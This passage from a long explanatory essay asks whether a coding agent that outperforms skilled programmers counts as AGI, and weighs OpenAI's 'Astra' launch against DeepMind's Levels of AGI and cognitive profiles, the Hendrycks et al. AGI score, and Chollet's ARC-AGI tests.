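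OpenAI did not show at the launch that Astra had reached that minimum. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that Astra's most striking scores came from closed problems with known answers, in fields such as math and computer security. OpenAI left out GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The omission proves nothing about Astra's ability, but GDPval is closer to OpenAI's definition of AGI than the tests whose results OpenAI published. Astra also did extremely well on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning unfamiliar games, but the organization behind the test said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

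Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote a few days later that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). In the same post he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were on the way, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. He had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI existed, but by that he meant an agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Between the two announcements, he said that AGI didn't matter, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

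Sam Altman had dismissed AGI on a podcast as "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the magazine he strongly expected Astra to fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. He may well be right, but one such failure would be weak evidence that Astra isn't AGI, since an AGI only has to do most or almost all cognitive tasks. Brockman's and Huang's statements are weak evidence that it is, because both men benefit from excitement about Astra and neither identified a threshold that it had crossed and earlier models had not.

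### Whether a good enough programmer can do any office job

A better argument for the claim is that code is versatile. Much office work consists of moving and transforming information on a computer, which programs can do. A coding agent can write and run a program for one job, then do the same for the next. So an agent that is good enough at coding may already be a general office worker.

Suppose the online shop asks its agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent could write a program that compares the invoices with the shop's bank payments, have its language model draft a polite email to each late customer, and repeat this every Monday. The language model can supply the judgment while ordinary code does the rest, so the agent doesn't have to write a program with good judgment. That makes this argument more realistic than the one about a perfect programmer who could write any program.

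One practical obstacle is that many applications have no convenient way for another program to control them. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that, according to Brockman, developers had spent years building connectors for this purpose. Astra can often work without these connectors because it reads the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

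Even with full control of a computer, an agent is a general worker only if four other assumptions hold.

A coding agent can only do work that takes place on a computer. It can order boxes for the shop but can't pack them. Many definitions of AGI exclude physical work, so this limit doesn't necessarily prevent an agent from being AGI.

Someone also has to be able to state the goal. The shop's owner might ask the agent to negotiate her rent down. When the landlord offers a lower rent in return for a ten-year lease, she might realize that she cares more about being free to leave. A good negotiator would have asked about that first. The agent could ask too, but knowing what to ask isn't a programming skill.

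The agent must be able to tell whether the result is good. With invoices this is easy, because the money either arrives or doesn't. In Sequoia's recruiting example, nobody would know for months whether the candidate was right for the job. The agent also treated people posting less online as a possible sign that they were unhappy at work, but they might just have been busy. The example ends with a draft email, so it shows that an agent can search resourcefully but not that it can recruit.

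Finally, the agent needs access to the knowledge the job requires. The shop's bookkeeper might know that one late customer always pays after the harvest and takes offense at reminders. If she has never written this down, the agent will send him a well-worded reminder and perhaps lose his business. Keeping good notes could only help it avoid repeating the mistake.

Astra's results suggest that these assumptions often fail. OpenAI considers it state of the art at software engineering, but according to Business Standard it scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks. Without scores for people on the same tasks, these results don't show whether Astra is better than an office worker. But they suggest that great skill at programming isn't enough to automate most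 office work, even when it's all done on a computer. Code's versatility helps explain why coding agents are useful far beyond programming, but many of their remaining failures won't disappear if they become better programmers.

### Training on tasks that a computer can check

One objection to treating coding skill as evidence of general intelligence is that AI companies can train models to program more easily than to do most other things. In reinforcement learning, a computer can test millions of a model's programs and reward the ones that work, without a person reading any of the code.

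Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks this is one reason models are so uneven, according to *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of online notes on the subject. Models do best where a computer can check the answer, as in math and code. He also attributes the unevenness to accidents in the choice of training data. Karpathy says GPT-4 played much better chess than GPT-3.5 mainly because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data, though the improvement had looked like a benefit of making the model larger.

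A simple calculation shows how such training weakens the evidence. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a new system is generally intelligent, and that any generally intelligent system would pass a hard programming test. If only 5% of other systems could pass, then a pass raises the chance to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 69%

Suppose instead that companies train their systems so heavily on code that 80% of those without general intelligence would also pass. The 0.05 becomes 0.80, and the same score raises the chance that a system has general intelligence from 10% to only 12%. These numbers are invented, but they show why it matters how a system came to be good at programming.

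Training on code might also make a model better at other things. To fix a large program, an agent has to break the problem into parts, notice when something has gone wrong and abandon bad ideas. These habits would also be useful to a recruiter or a lawyer. If they carry over, companies that train on code are partly training general ability, and the 80% figure is too high. The models' other scores offer some evidence about whether this happens.

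### Whether AI abilities rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people more than a century ago and explained it with a general factor of intelligence, known as g. The simplest version of the idea, applied to AI, is

z = a × g + e

Here z is a model's score on one test relative to other models, g is its general ability, a is how strongly the test depends on that ability, and e is the part of the score specific to the test. If z and g are standardized and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their values of a. For example, two tests that each have an a of 0.9 have a correlation of 0.81.

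In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that a single component explained nearly 80% of the variation in language models' scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI later analyzed newer models in a similar way and also found one main component, which it interpreted as general capability. The second component was high for models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at math and vision, and low for models with the opposite strengths. Epoch jokingly named it "Claudiness" because Claude models had the most of it. So even among benchmark tasks, skill as an agent is partly separate from other abilities.

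The general component supports a weak form of the claim from evidence. If a new model is much better at coding than the last one, it will probably be better at most other things that benchmarks measure. Astra similarly improved at both programming and operating a computer.

But a correlation compares models with one another, not with people. Imagine that three successive models score 20%, 50% and 80% on programming, and 2%, 5% and 8% on negotiation. The correlation is perfect, but even the model that is best at programming is still very bad at negotiation.

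The correlation might also exist only because newer models tend to be trained with more computing power and data, just as children with bigger feet know more words because both increase with age. If a company improves a model's coding by making the model larger, its other abilities will probably improve too. If the company trains it only for programming contests, as Nvidia did with its small Nemotron model, its other abilities might not improve.

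Most benchmarks also consist of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so a strong correlation between coding and math is little evidence about harder-to-check work such as negotiation. METR's recent tasks that required judgment are an exception, and models did worse on them than on coding. Benchmark correlations make it likely that an excellent coding agent has many other abilities, but they can't show that it has almost all the abilities people have.

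### How much the gaps matter

This unevenness is called jaggedness. In 2023, Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, and his co-authors described a "jagged technological frontier", in which AI does some tasks easily but fails at others that seem about as difficult. Karpathy began writing about "jagged intelligence" the following year, according to O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*.

In his spring 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd argued that the gaps in models' abilities were too large for them to count as AGI. Models were superhuman at some cognitive tasks, he wrote, but worse than almost all humans at others. They couldn't manage anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They were bad at visual navigation, at dealing with people who were trying to cheat them, and at learning from experience over more than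 about a week. They still couldn't match children at Pokémon.

Some of his examples may be out of date. Astra can finish the puzzle game Portal in a few hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. It also navigates websites much better than earlier models. But OpenAI's launch demonstrations didn't include anything like supervising a contractor for three weeks.

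A common reply to Todd is that the models already have enough intelligence and only need a better harness. The LessWrong author thinks current models could even make a peanut butter sandwich, given a few weeks' work and some advances in robotics. Todd answers that some of the gaps seem to be in the models' basic skills, and that if the right harness doesn't exist yet, neither does AGI. The second point is convincing on whether AGI has arrived, though a missing harness might take much less time to build than a better model.

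Another reply, made in the *Nature* article, is that people have gaps too. The article is right that an AGI doesn't have to be perfect, but this doesn't excuse failures at ordinary tasks. The gaps on Todd's list are in things that nearly everyone can do, and employers don't usually have to plan around such gaps in people. A lawyer who can't program, for example, can still hire a decorator and remember next month what went wrong.

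Mollick is more willing to use the word. In April 2025 he wrote that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 could credibly be seen as "Jagged AGI" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant that they were superhuman in enough areas to change how people live and work, but so unreliable that an expert often had to work out where they could help. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, adds a similar qualification in response to the *Nature* comment. Mollick and Todd disagree more about the word than about what the models can do. Todd worries that if people hear that AGI is already here but see little change, they will expect little from the much more capable systems that may follow.

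In *The Shape of AI*, Mollick (2025) applies the idea of a weak link to whole jobs, which AI can't automate if it fails at one essential part. This helps explain how a system can be superhuman in many areas and change so little. Suppose a job has ten steps, and an agent succeeds 99% of the time at nine of them but only 20% of the time at the tenth. If the steps are independent and nobody corrects its mistakes, it completes the job about 18% of the time. Making the nine good steps perfect raises this only to 20%, while improving the weak step to 95% raises it to 87%. If the nine good steps are programming, improving the agent's programming would barely help, but progress on the tenth step could make the agent useful very suddenly.

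Opinions differ on how long the weak steps will last. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* describes the popular expectation that AI will soon be so far ahead at everything that its unevenness won't matter, as happened in chess. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, expects large gaps to persist even while AI transforms the economy. Her *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* describes an Anthropic model that ran a small shop for the company's employees. It invented a payment address, so it couldn't collect some of what it was owed, and it sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. It also told a customer it would be waiting by the store in a navy blazer and a red tie.

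## Definitions that require breadth across human abilities

Researchers at Google DeepMind define AGI so that no amount of skill in one field is enough. A separate group of more than 30 researchers, including Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, does the same. Both groups compare AI with people across a wide range of abilities, but they differ on which abilities to include and which people to compare it with.

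### DeepMind's levels of AGI

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI", which separates how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI to Goertzel, is a co-author. The examples in the table below come from the paper, and "None yet" means as of 2023, when it first came out.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
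|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | The chess program Stockfish | None yet |

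A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones, which involve managing one's own thinking and learning. These include learning a new skill, knowing when to ask for help, and working out what other people know or want. Morris and colleagues consider learning essential because nobody can prepare a system in advance for everything people might ask it to do.

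The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, which for a coding agent means people who can program. An agent that "outperforms a skilled programmer" could therefore be at any level from 2 to 5, depending on which programmer it outperforms. Its level also depends on who counts as having the skill, because the median is much lower among everyone who has taken a programming course than among professionals.

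On the grid by Morris and colleagues, a system that programmed better than anyone alive but could do nothing else would be "Superhuman Narrow AI", in the same cell as Stockfish. But most coding agents contain a general language model, and the grid ranks a general system by the level it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 the researchers rated the best language models "Competent Narrow AI" at simple coding and short essays, but only "Emerging AGI" overall.

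If five of 100 cognitive tasks involve programming, an agent could be superhuman at those five, match the median skilled adult at another 30, and be only a little better than an unskilled person at the other 65. It would be an Emerging AGI, and would remain one even if its programming became ten times better. To become a Competent AGI, the level Morris and colleagues think is closest to what most people have meant by "AGI", it would have to improve at tasks other than programming.

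Morris and colleagues don't specify how many other tasks the agent must reach the median on. Their rule for ranking systems refers to "most" tasks, so the agent might need only 16 more, for a total of 51. But when they discuss testing, they expect the required share to be "very high", though probably not 100%. If it were 90%, the agent would need 55 more. They also leave open which tasks to include and whether some should be compulsory. Without answers to these questions, nobody can say for certain which cell a real system belongs in.

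It is easier to show that a system isn't an AGI, because testers only have to find things that people can typically do and the system can't. Morris and colleagues also want testers to be able to keep adding new tasks, because no list could cover everything a general system might do. They discuss five tests by the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a bug-free 10,000-line program, and turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into symbols. A superhuman coder would pass the programming test and perhaps the one about proofs. Morris and colleagues aren't sure that even a system that passed all five would be an AGI.

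The grid also has no place for a system that is neither narrow nor fully general. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a category between the two columns and gives language-model systems specialized for medicine as examples. A coding agent built on a language model would fit there too. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality in 2025, based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. An evaluator could then record that an agent had learned bookkeeping and customer service as well as programming, even if it was still far from doing most cognitive work.

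In Levels of AGI, Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, so a coding agent would not be ruled out for acting only when a person gives it a task. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, requires a "highly autonomous" system. Morris and colleagues also think a system should count once it has shown that it can do the tasks, whether or not anyone uses it. This avoids a problem with the definition of the automated coder, which depends on a choice that no AI company is likely to face.

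### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

DeepMind researchers have since proposed a way to measure breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

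Testers would give an AI system and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. For each faculty, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms. This would produce a profile of ten percentiles, with no overall score. The profiles in the paper are for imaginary systems, because good tests don't yet exist for several faculties, including learning, attention and social cognition.

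Parts of programming fall under five of the ten faculties. Understanding code belongs to perception, writing it to generation, picking up a new programming language to learning, knowledge of coding to memory, and designing algorithms to problem solving. A superhuman coder would do very well on these parts but could still fail to recognize a face, notice that a customer is annoyed, or judge how sure it should be of an answer.

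Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Suppose 5% of these people can program. An agent that could only just write a working program would then outperform about 95% of the sample at writing code. Levels of AGI would rank the same agent near the bottom, because it uses a different comparison group, which would include only the 5% who can program. It is easy to reach a high percentile of the general population in programming because so few people have learned it.

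A profile can also hide gaps inside a faculty. Problem solving, for example, includes algorithms, intuitive physics and everyday reasoning about cause and effect. If testers averaged the results, great skill with algorithms could make up for not knowing that a full glass spills when tipped. Burnell and colleagues suggest more sophisticated statistical methods as an alternative to averaging, but reducing hundreds of scores to ten still requires combining them.

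They consider it significant if a system scores above the human median in all ten faculties. Most people wouldn't meet this standard, even though half of them are above the median in any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Mental abilities are correlated in people, so the real share would be higher. It would be one in 11 if scores followed a normal distribution and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5.

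Burnell and colleagues don't treat a good profile as proof that a system can do a job. An employer who wanted an agent to run the online shop would still have to try it out there. They also think a serious weakness in any faculty would probably prevent a system from doing some things most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers still need to test this.

### Ten abilities and a total

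The other group does combine everything into one number. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on this from 0% to 100%, where only 100% is AGI.

Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines the work of the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. For over a century, psychologists have given people many mental tests and used a method called factor analysis to find which scores rise and fall together. People who are good at remembering a list of digits, for example, tend to be good at remembering a list of words, which suggests that the two tests draw on a shared ability. CHC theory organizes these results as a hierarchy, with general intelligence divided into broad abilities, such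 as visual processing, and each of those into narrow ones, such as scanning a maze for the way out. Most major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow CHC theory to some extent.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided that weight among narrower abilities. A system's total score is the sum of the points it earns. Reading and writing, for example, is split into recognizing letters and words (1%), reading comprehension (3%), writing (3%) and knowledge of English usage (3%). For science, a system gets 1% if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and 2% if it is proficient in at least two. A top mark in the Advanced Placement exam, which American high-school students take for college credit, shows proficiency in chemistry or biology, as long as the system hasn't memorized the answers.

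| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

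These scores are from October 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two results. Anyone can score a newer model, because the definition describes tasks instead of prescribing fixed questions, and people can grade the answers by hand. Different graders may therefore reach different totals.

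### How a perfect programmer would score

Hendrycks and colleagues don't list programming. They say they want to measure basic cognitive abilities, so they leave out specialized knowledge that is valuable at work. A coding agent can therefore earn points only for abilities it needs for programming.

The table below gives two rough estimates of the score for a hypothetical system that can do any programming job at least as well as the best human but is weak at everything else. The system works only with text, so it can't see or hear, and it forgets everything when a session ends. The low estimate includes only what a programmer clearly needs, and the high one gives the system the benefit of the doubt.

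| Ability | Low | High | Where the points come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0% | 2% | Perhaps common sense, to understand what users want |
| Reading and writing | 4% | 10% | Reading specifications, and perhaps writing good documentation |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% | Arithmetic and algebra, and perhaps geometry, probability and calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3% | 10% | Deduction and planning, and perhaps finding hidden rules and guessing what people think |
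| Working memory | 2% | 2% | Keeping track of text |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | None |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 0% | 4% | Perhaps listing ideas and solutions quickly |
| Visual processing | 0% | 0% | None |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 0% | None |
| Speed | 3% | 3% | Reading, writing and calculating quickly |
| **Total** | **16%** | **41%** | |

Even the high estimate is well below GPT-5's 57%, although GPT-5 is a much worse programmer than the imagined system. The low estimate is also below GPT-4's 27%. Under this definition, then, outperforming a skilled programmer is far from enough to be AGI. The example doesn't refute the claim from evidence, because the system is imaginary, and perhaps nobody could build such a good programmer without giving it most of the missing abilities.

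GPT-5's successors could have become far better programmers without scoring any higher than it did. GPT-5 fell 43 percentage points short of a full score, and 39 of those points were for memory, vision, hearing and speed. It already had full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing.

A system also doesn't need to be able to program to score 100%. Most well-educated adults have never written a program. Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate term, "Recursive AI", for a system that could carry out all of AI research and development without human help and so produce much better AI. They think it could arrive before or after AGI. Recursive AI is therefore more relevant than the AGI score to someone who is mainly worried about AI speeding up AI research.

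### Equal weights and missing abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally to emphasize breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. Psychological theory doesn't require hearing, which includes speech and musical ability, to count for exactly as much as reasoning. GPT-5's score depends heavily on the weights. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20%, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, the same test results would give it 74%. If the three memory abilities each counted for 20% instead, it would score 44%.

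Weighting abilities equally also produces odd results for people. A deaf historian would lose about 12 points, ten for auditory processing and two for the part of working memory that involves sound, but no one would call her less generally intelligent than a hearing colleague. Even if the score is meant only for machines, it is strange to deny that a system is AGI just because it can't keep a rhythm.

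A system needs every point to reach 100%, whatever the weights. The weights matter only for comparisons below 100%, which are what most people will see. It isn't safe to conclude from a score of 57% that a system is "more than halfway to AGI", though they will read it that way. The last few points might take much longer than the first 57, or a single advance in memory might supply many of the remaining points at once.

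A total score can also hide the lack of an essential ability. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% for storing long-term memories. It would have a kind of amnesia and would have to relearn its surroundings in every conversation. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

A stricter method would be to use the system's lowest score, or to multiply the ten scores together, so that a zero anywhere makes the result zero. But GPT-4 and GPT-5 would then both have scored 0%, because neither could store long-term memories, and the result would not have reflected improvements in other abilities between 2023 and 2025. Adding the scores captures those improvements but is too generous to a system with a crippling weakness. Reporting all ten scores separately avoids both problems, though ten numbers are harder to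 report briefly than one.

### Using human tests on machines

Intelligence tests can be short because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who defines 20 difficult words correctly probably knows thousands of others, and someone who passes a physics exam can usually explain why a glass of water spills. An AI system might do the difficult part and fail at the easy part, so these tests, like Hume's hiring exam, may be less informative about machines. CHC theory also describes how abilities vary among people, and the abilities of machines may group differently, although benchmark scores for AI models also tend to rise together.

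DeepMind's researchers share some of this concern. Morris and colleagues warn that researchers need to check whether a psychological test suits machines before using it on them. Burnell and colleagues think some human faculties may not matter for AI, and they expect AI to have abilities people lack. A language model, for instance, receives text directly, without making out letters on a page.

Hendrycks and colleagues can reasonably reply that their definition concerns whether a machine matches a person, so a list of human abilities is the right place to start even if machines work differently. They also test many narrow abilities separately, so they have to infer less from each result. To detect memorized answers, they recommend rephrasing questions or asking similar new ones. These measures make their score more informative than an ordinary intelligence test would be, but they don't remove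 the problem, because a few exams still have to represent all of science.

It is harder to decide which kinds of help a system should be allowed to use. Suppose the online shop's coding agent can't remember anything from one day to the next, so it keeps notes in a file and reads them every morning. The owner might not care whether this is real memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish real abilities from "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to compensate for a weakness. One example is putting an entire codebase into a model's working memory because the model can't learn it permanently. They argue that this is expensive and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. They would presumably object to the agent's notes too.

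Critics can reply that this distinction is arbitrary. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which also uses a strength (writing) to compensate for a weakness (reasoning without writing anything down), yet nobody deducts points for it. People compensate too, with diaries and shopping lists. A machine might also consist of four simple programs that are each stupid but can hold an intelligent conversation when connected. A tester who disconnected them, on the grounds that each was using the others as tools, would conclude that the machine had no intelligence. If future AI systems consist of many such parts, the definition could fail to recognize one that almost everyone would call AGI.

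This objection refutes the claim that every AGI would score 100%, but not the claim that anything scoring 100% is an AGI, because a system that relies on notes might be an AGI with a lower score. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to need both claims, since they present the score as a definition. They could still insist that a system that can't learn permanently isn't an AGI, however good its notes are, and for work that takes weeks they may be right.

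Burnell and colleagues take almost the opposite approach. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, and give the people in the comparison group the same tools. This is closer to how people use coding agents, but the tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. A better harness could also make the same model appear more intelligent, just as a calculator could make a person appear more intelligent. Burnell and colleagues conclude that testers have to decide separately for each test which tools to allow.

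### Which humans an AGI has to match

All of these definitions compare machines with humans, but not all of them set a standard that a single human could meet. Some people would call a system AGI once it could replace workers in more than half of all jobs. They reason that an average person can do an average number of jobs after some training, so an AGI should be able to do the same. But nobody can do most jobs, including surgery, accounting and translation, as well as the people who do them for a living. A machine that could would be far more capable than any individual, so this is a test for superintelligence, and a machine as capable as an ordinary person would fail it.

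Levels of AGI has a similar problem, because the comparison group changes with every task. A Competent AGI must match the median lawyer at law, the median accountant at accounting and the median programmer at programming. Someone who is above the median only in her own profession and a couple of hobbies falls far short of this standard. OpenAI's definition is even more demanding, and Morris and colleagues think it corresponds better to their fourth level, Exceptional AGI.

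Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately aim to match the skills that well-educated individuals often have, rather than the combined expertise of everyone. Still, they acknowledge that a score of 100% describes someone highly proficient in every area they test, which is more than a college degree requires. Many good lawyers, for example, would fail a high-school chemistry exam today. A system needs top marks in Advanced Placement exams, or equivalent evidence, in several subjects, and such a mark often puts a student in roughly the top fifth of those who take the exam.

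"Better than a skilled programmer" has the opposite fault. It compares a machine with people chosen for one skill and leaves out almost everything else they can do. The programmer who fixes the shop's tax bug can also calm an angry customer, find her way to a new office and remember next year what she learned from the bug. Nobody mentions these abilities in a programming contest because every human contestant has them.

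The following table compares the definitions by whether a person could meet them, and whether the imaginary system that can only program would.

| Standard | Whom the system has to match | Would an ordinary educated adult meet it? | Would the perfect programmer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than a skilled programmer | One profession | Only if they programmed very well | Yes |
| Above the median in all ten faculties | Adults with a high-school education | Probably not, though some would | No |
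| AGI score of 100% | A highly proficient, well-educated adult | Very few would | No |
| Competent AGI | The median skilled adult at each of most tasks | No | No |
| More than half of all jobs | Workers in each job | No, unless training is allowed | No |

One compromise would be to require a machine to match everything one particular person can do. The result would depend on the person chosen. For example, the machine would need to know French and calculus to match a French-speaking physicist, but not to match a carpenter who speaks only English and never learned calculus. Testers could choose several people and require the machine to match any one of them completely, but they would need to measure each person's abilities in great detail, including ones the person had never thought of as skills.

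The last row of the table depends on training because people are better at learning jobs than at doing unfamiliar ones without training. Many jobs, such as cashier, office assistant or assembly-line worker, take only a few weeks to learn. Someone who spoke all the necessary languages might be able to learn, one after another, the jobs that half of the world's workers do. Learning half of the occupations on an official list would be much harder for that person, because brain surgeon, nuclear engineer and cashier each count as one occupation.

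Allowing training therefore brings the half-of-all-jobs test much closer to what one person can do, as long as testers count workers instead of occupations. A machine that can't yet do any of the jobs could also pass. It wouldn't need to know how to program, but it would have to be able to learn an unfamiliar job from about as much instruction and practice as a new employee gets.

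## Tests of learning unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI and its rivals

Learning an unfamiliar job in a few weeks is stronger evidence of an ability to learn than doing a job well after twenty years of practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) applies this distinction to machines, arguing that high skill at a known task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task itself consists of learning a wide range of new skills. If he is right, outperforming a skilled programmer, even by a wide margin, can't show that a system is generally intelligent.

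### How developers can buy skill

According to Chollet, developers can increase a system's skill in two ways. They can build in their own knowledge of the task, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or they can give the system more training data. He imagines a program that stores every situation it has met, along with a good response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar old one. With unlimited practice data, this program could master any video game while hardly generalizing.

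One of his real examples is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found strategies within days that reliably beat it. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, whereas a strong human player can do well with a new character on the first try.

As with chess, skill is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person, because the machine's skill may come from its engineers' intelligence. Chollet considers a program that engineers wrote for one task no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

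He does not object to measuring skill when skill is all anyone wants. The online shop's manager can judge an agent by how many of her 200 jobs it completes. The agent's ability to learn matters to her if next year's jobs are unlike any it has seen.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. In simplified form,

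intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalization difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula also weights each task by its value and averages over the different courses of training a system might receive. Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that does a job. Prior knowledge is the share of the shortest successful program that the system already contains before practice. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives during practice, so a fast learner isn't penalized for extra practice it doesn't need. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution still missing, given both the system's starting point and the simplest program that handles every practice example. It is zero if practice covered everything in the test.

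Suppose a human programmer and a model each complete 80% of the tasks in a test. The human has programmed for ten years, while the model has trained on more code than anyone could read. The numbers below are invented.

| | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Prior knowledge | 0.2 | 0 |
| Experience | 0.6 | 4 |
| Intelligence at this task | 0.5 | 0.02 |

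The programmers are equally good, but the human is 25 times as intelligent by this measure. The human needed less information, which accounts for a factor of five, and faced jobs that were less like the practice examples, which accounts for another factor of five. Nobody can calculate the real numbers, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program that does a job. The formula is more useful as a list of what a fair comparison has to control for.

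Chollet's definition of intelligence gives a strange result as a definition of AGI, because a system that could already do every job in the world would score close to zero if none of the jobs required it to generalize. OpenAI's definition would count the same system as AGI. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, doubts that our ordinary idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. His argument is more convincing as a reason to distrust skill as evidence of intelligence than as an account of what everyone means by the word.

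### Puzzles with colored grids

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 puzzles shows about three pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and draw the result exactly. In one puzzle, a red shape slides until it touches a blue one. In another, a diagonal line bounces off a red obstacle. Each puzzle has a different rule, and the rules rely only on ideas that are close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry.

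A typical puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that now runs the tests. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of candidate rules. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but requires several steps of reasoning, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the test's launch that at least two people had solved each puzzle, while language models without a reasoning stage scored 0%. By July 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

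The foundation attributes much of the rise to real advances in reasoning, but it also thinks that some of the skill came from AI companies training their models on similar puzzles, perhaps by accident. A company can have a model invent puzzles like ARC's, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this millions of times. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the color codes from ARC's files, 3 for green and 6 for magenta, although the prompt hadn't mentioned them. Chollet had warned in 2019 against tests that use tasks for which anyone can generate new examples at will.

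### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a game

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored squares and can press a few keys or click on a square, but nobody explains the controls, rules or goal. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

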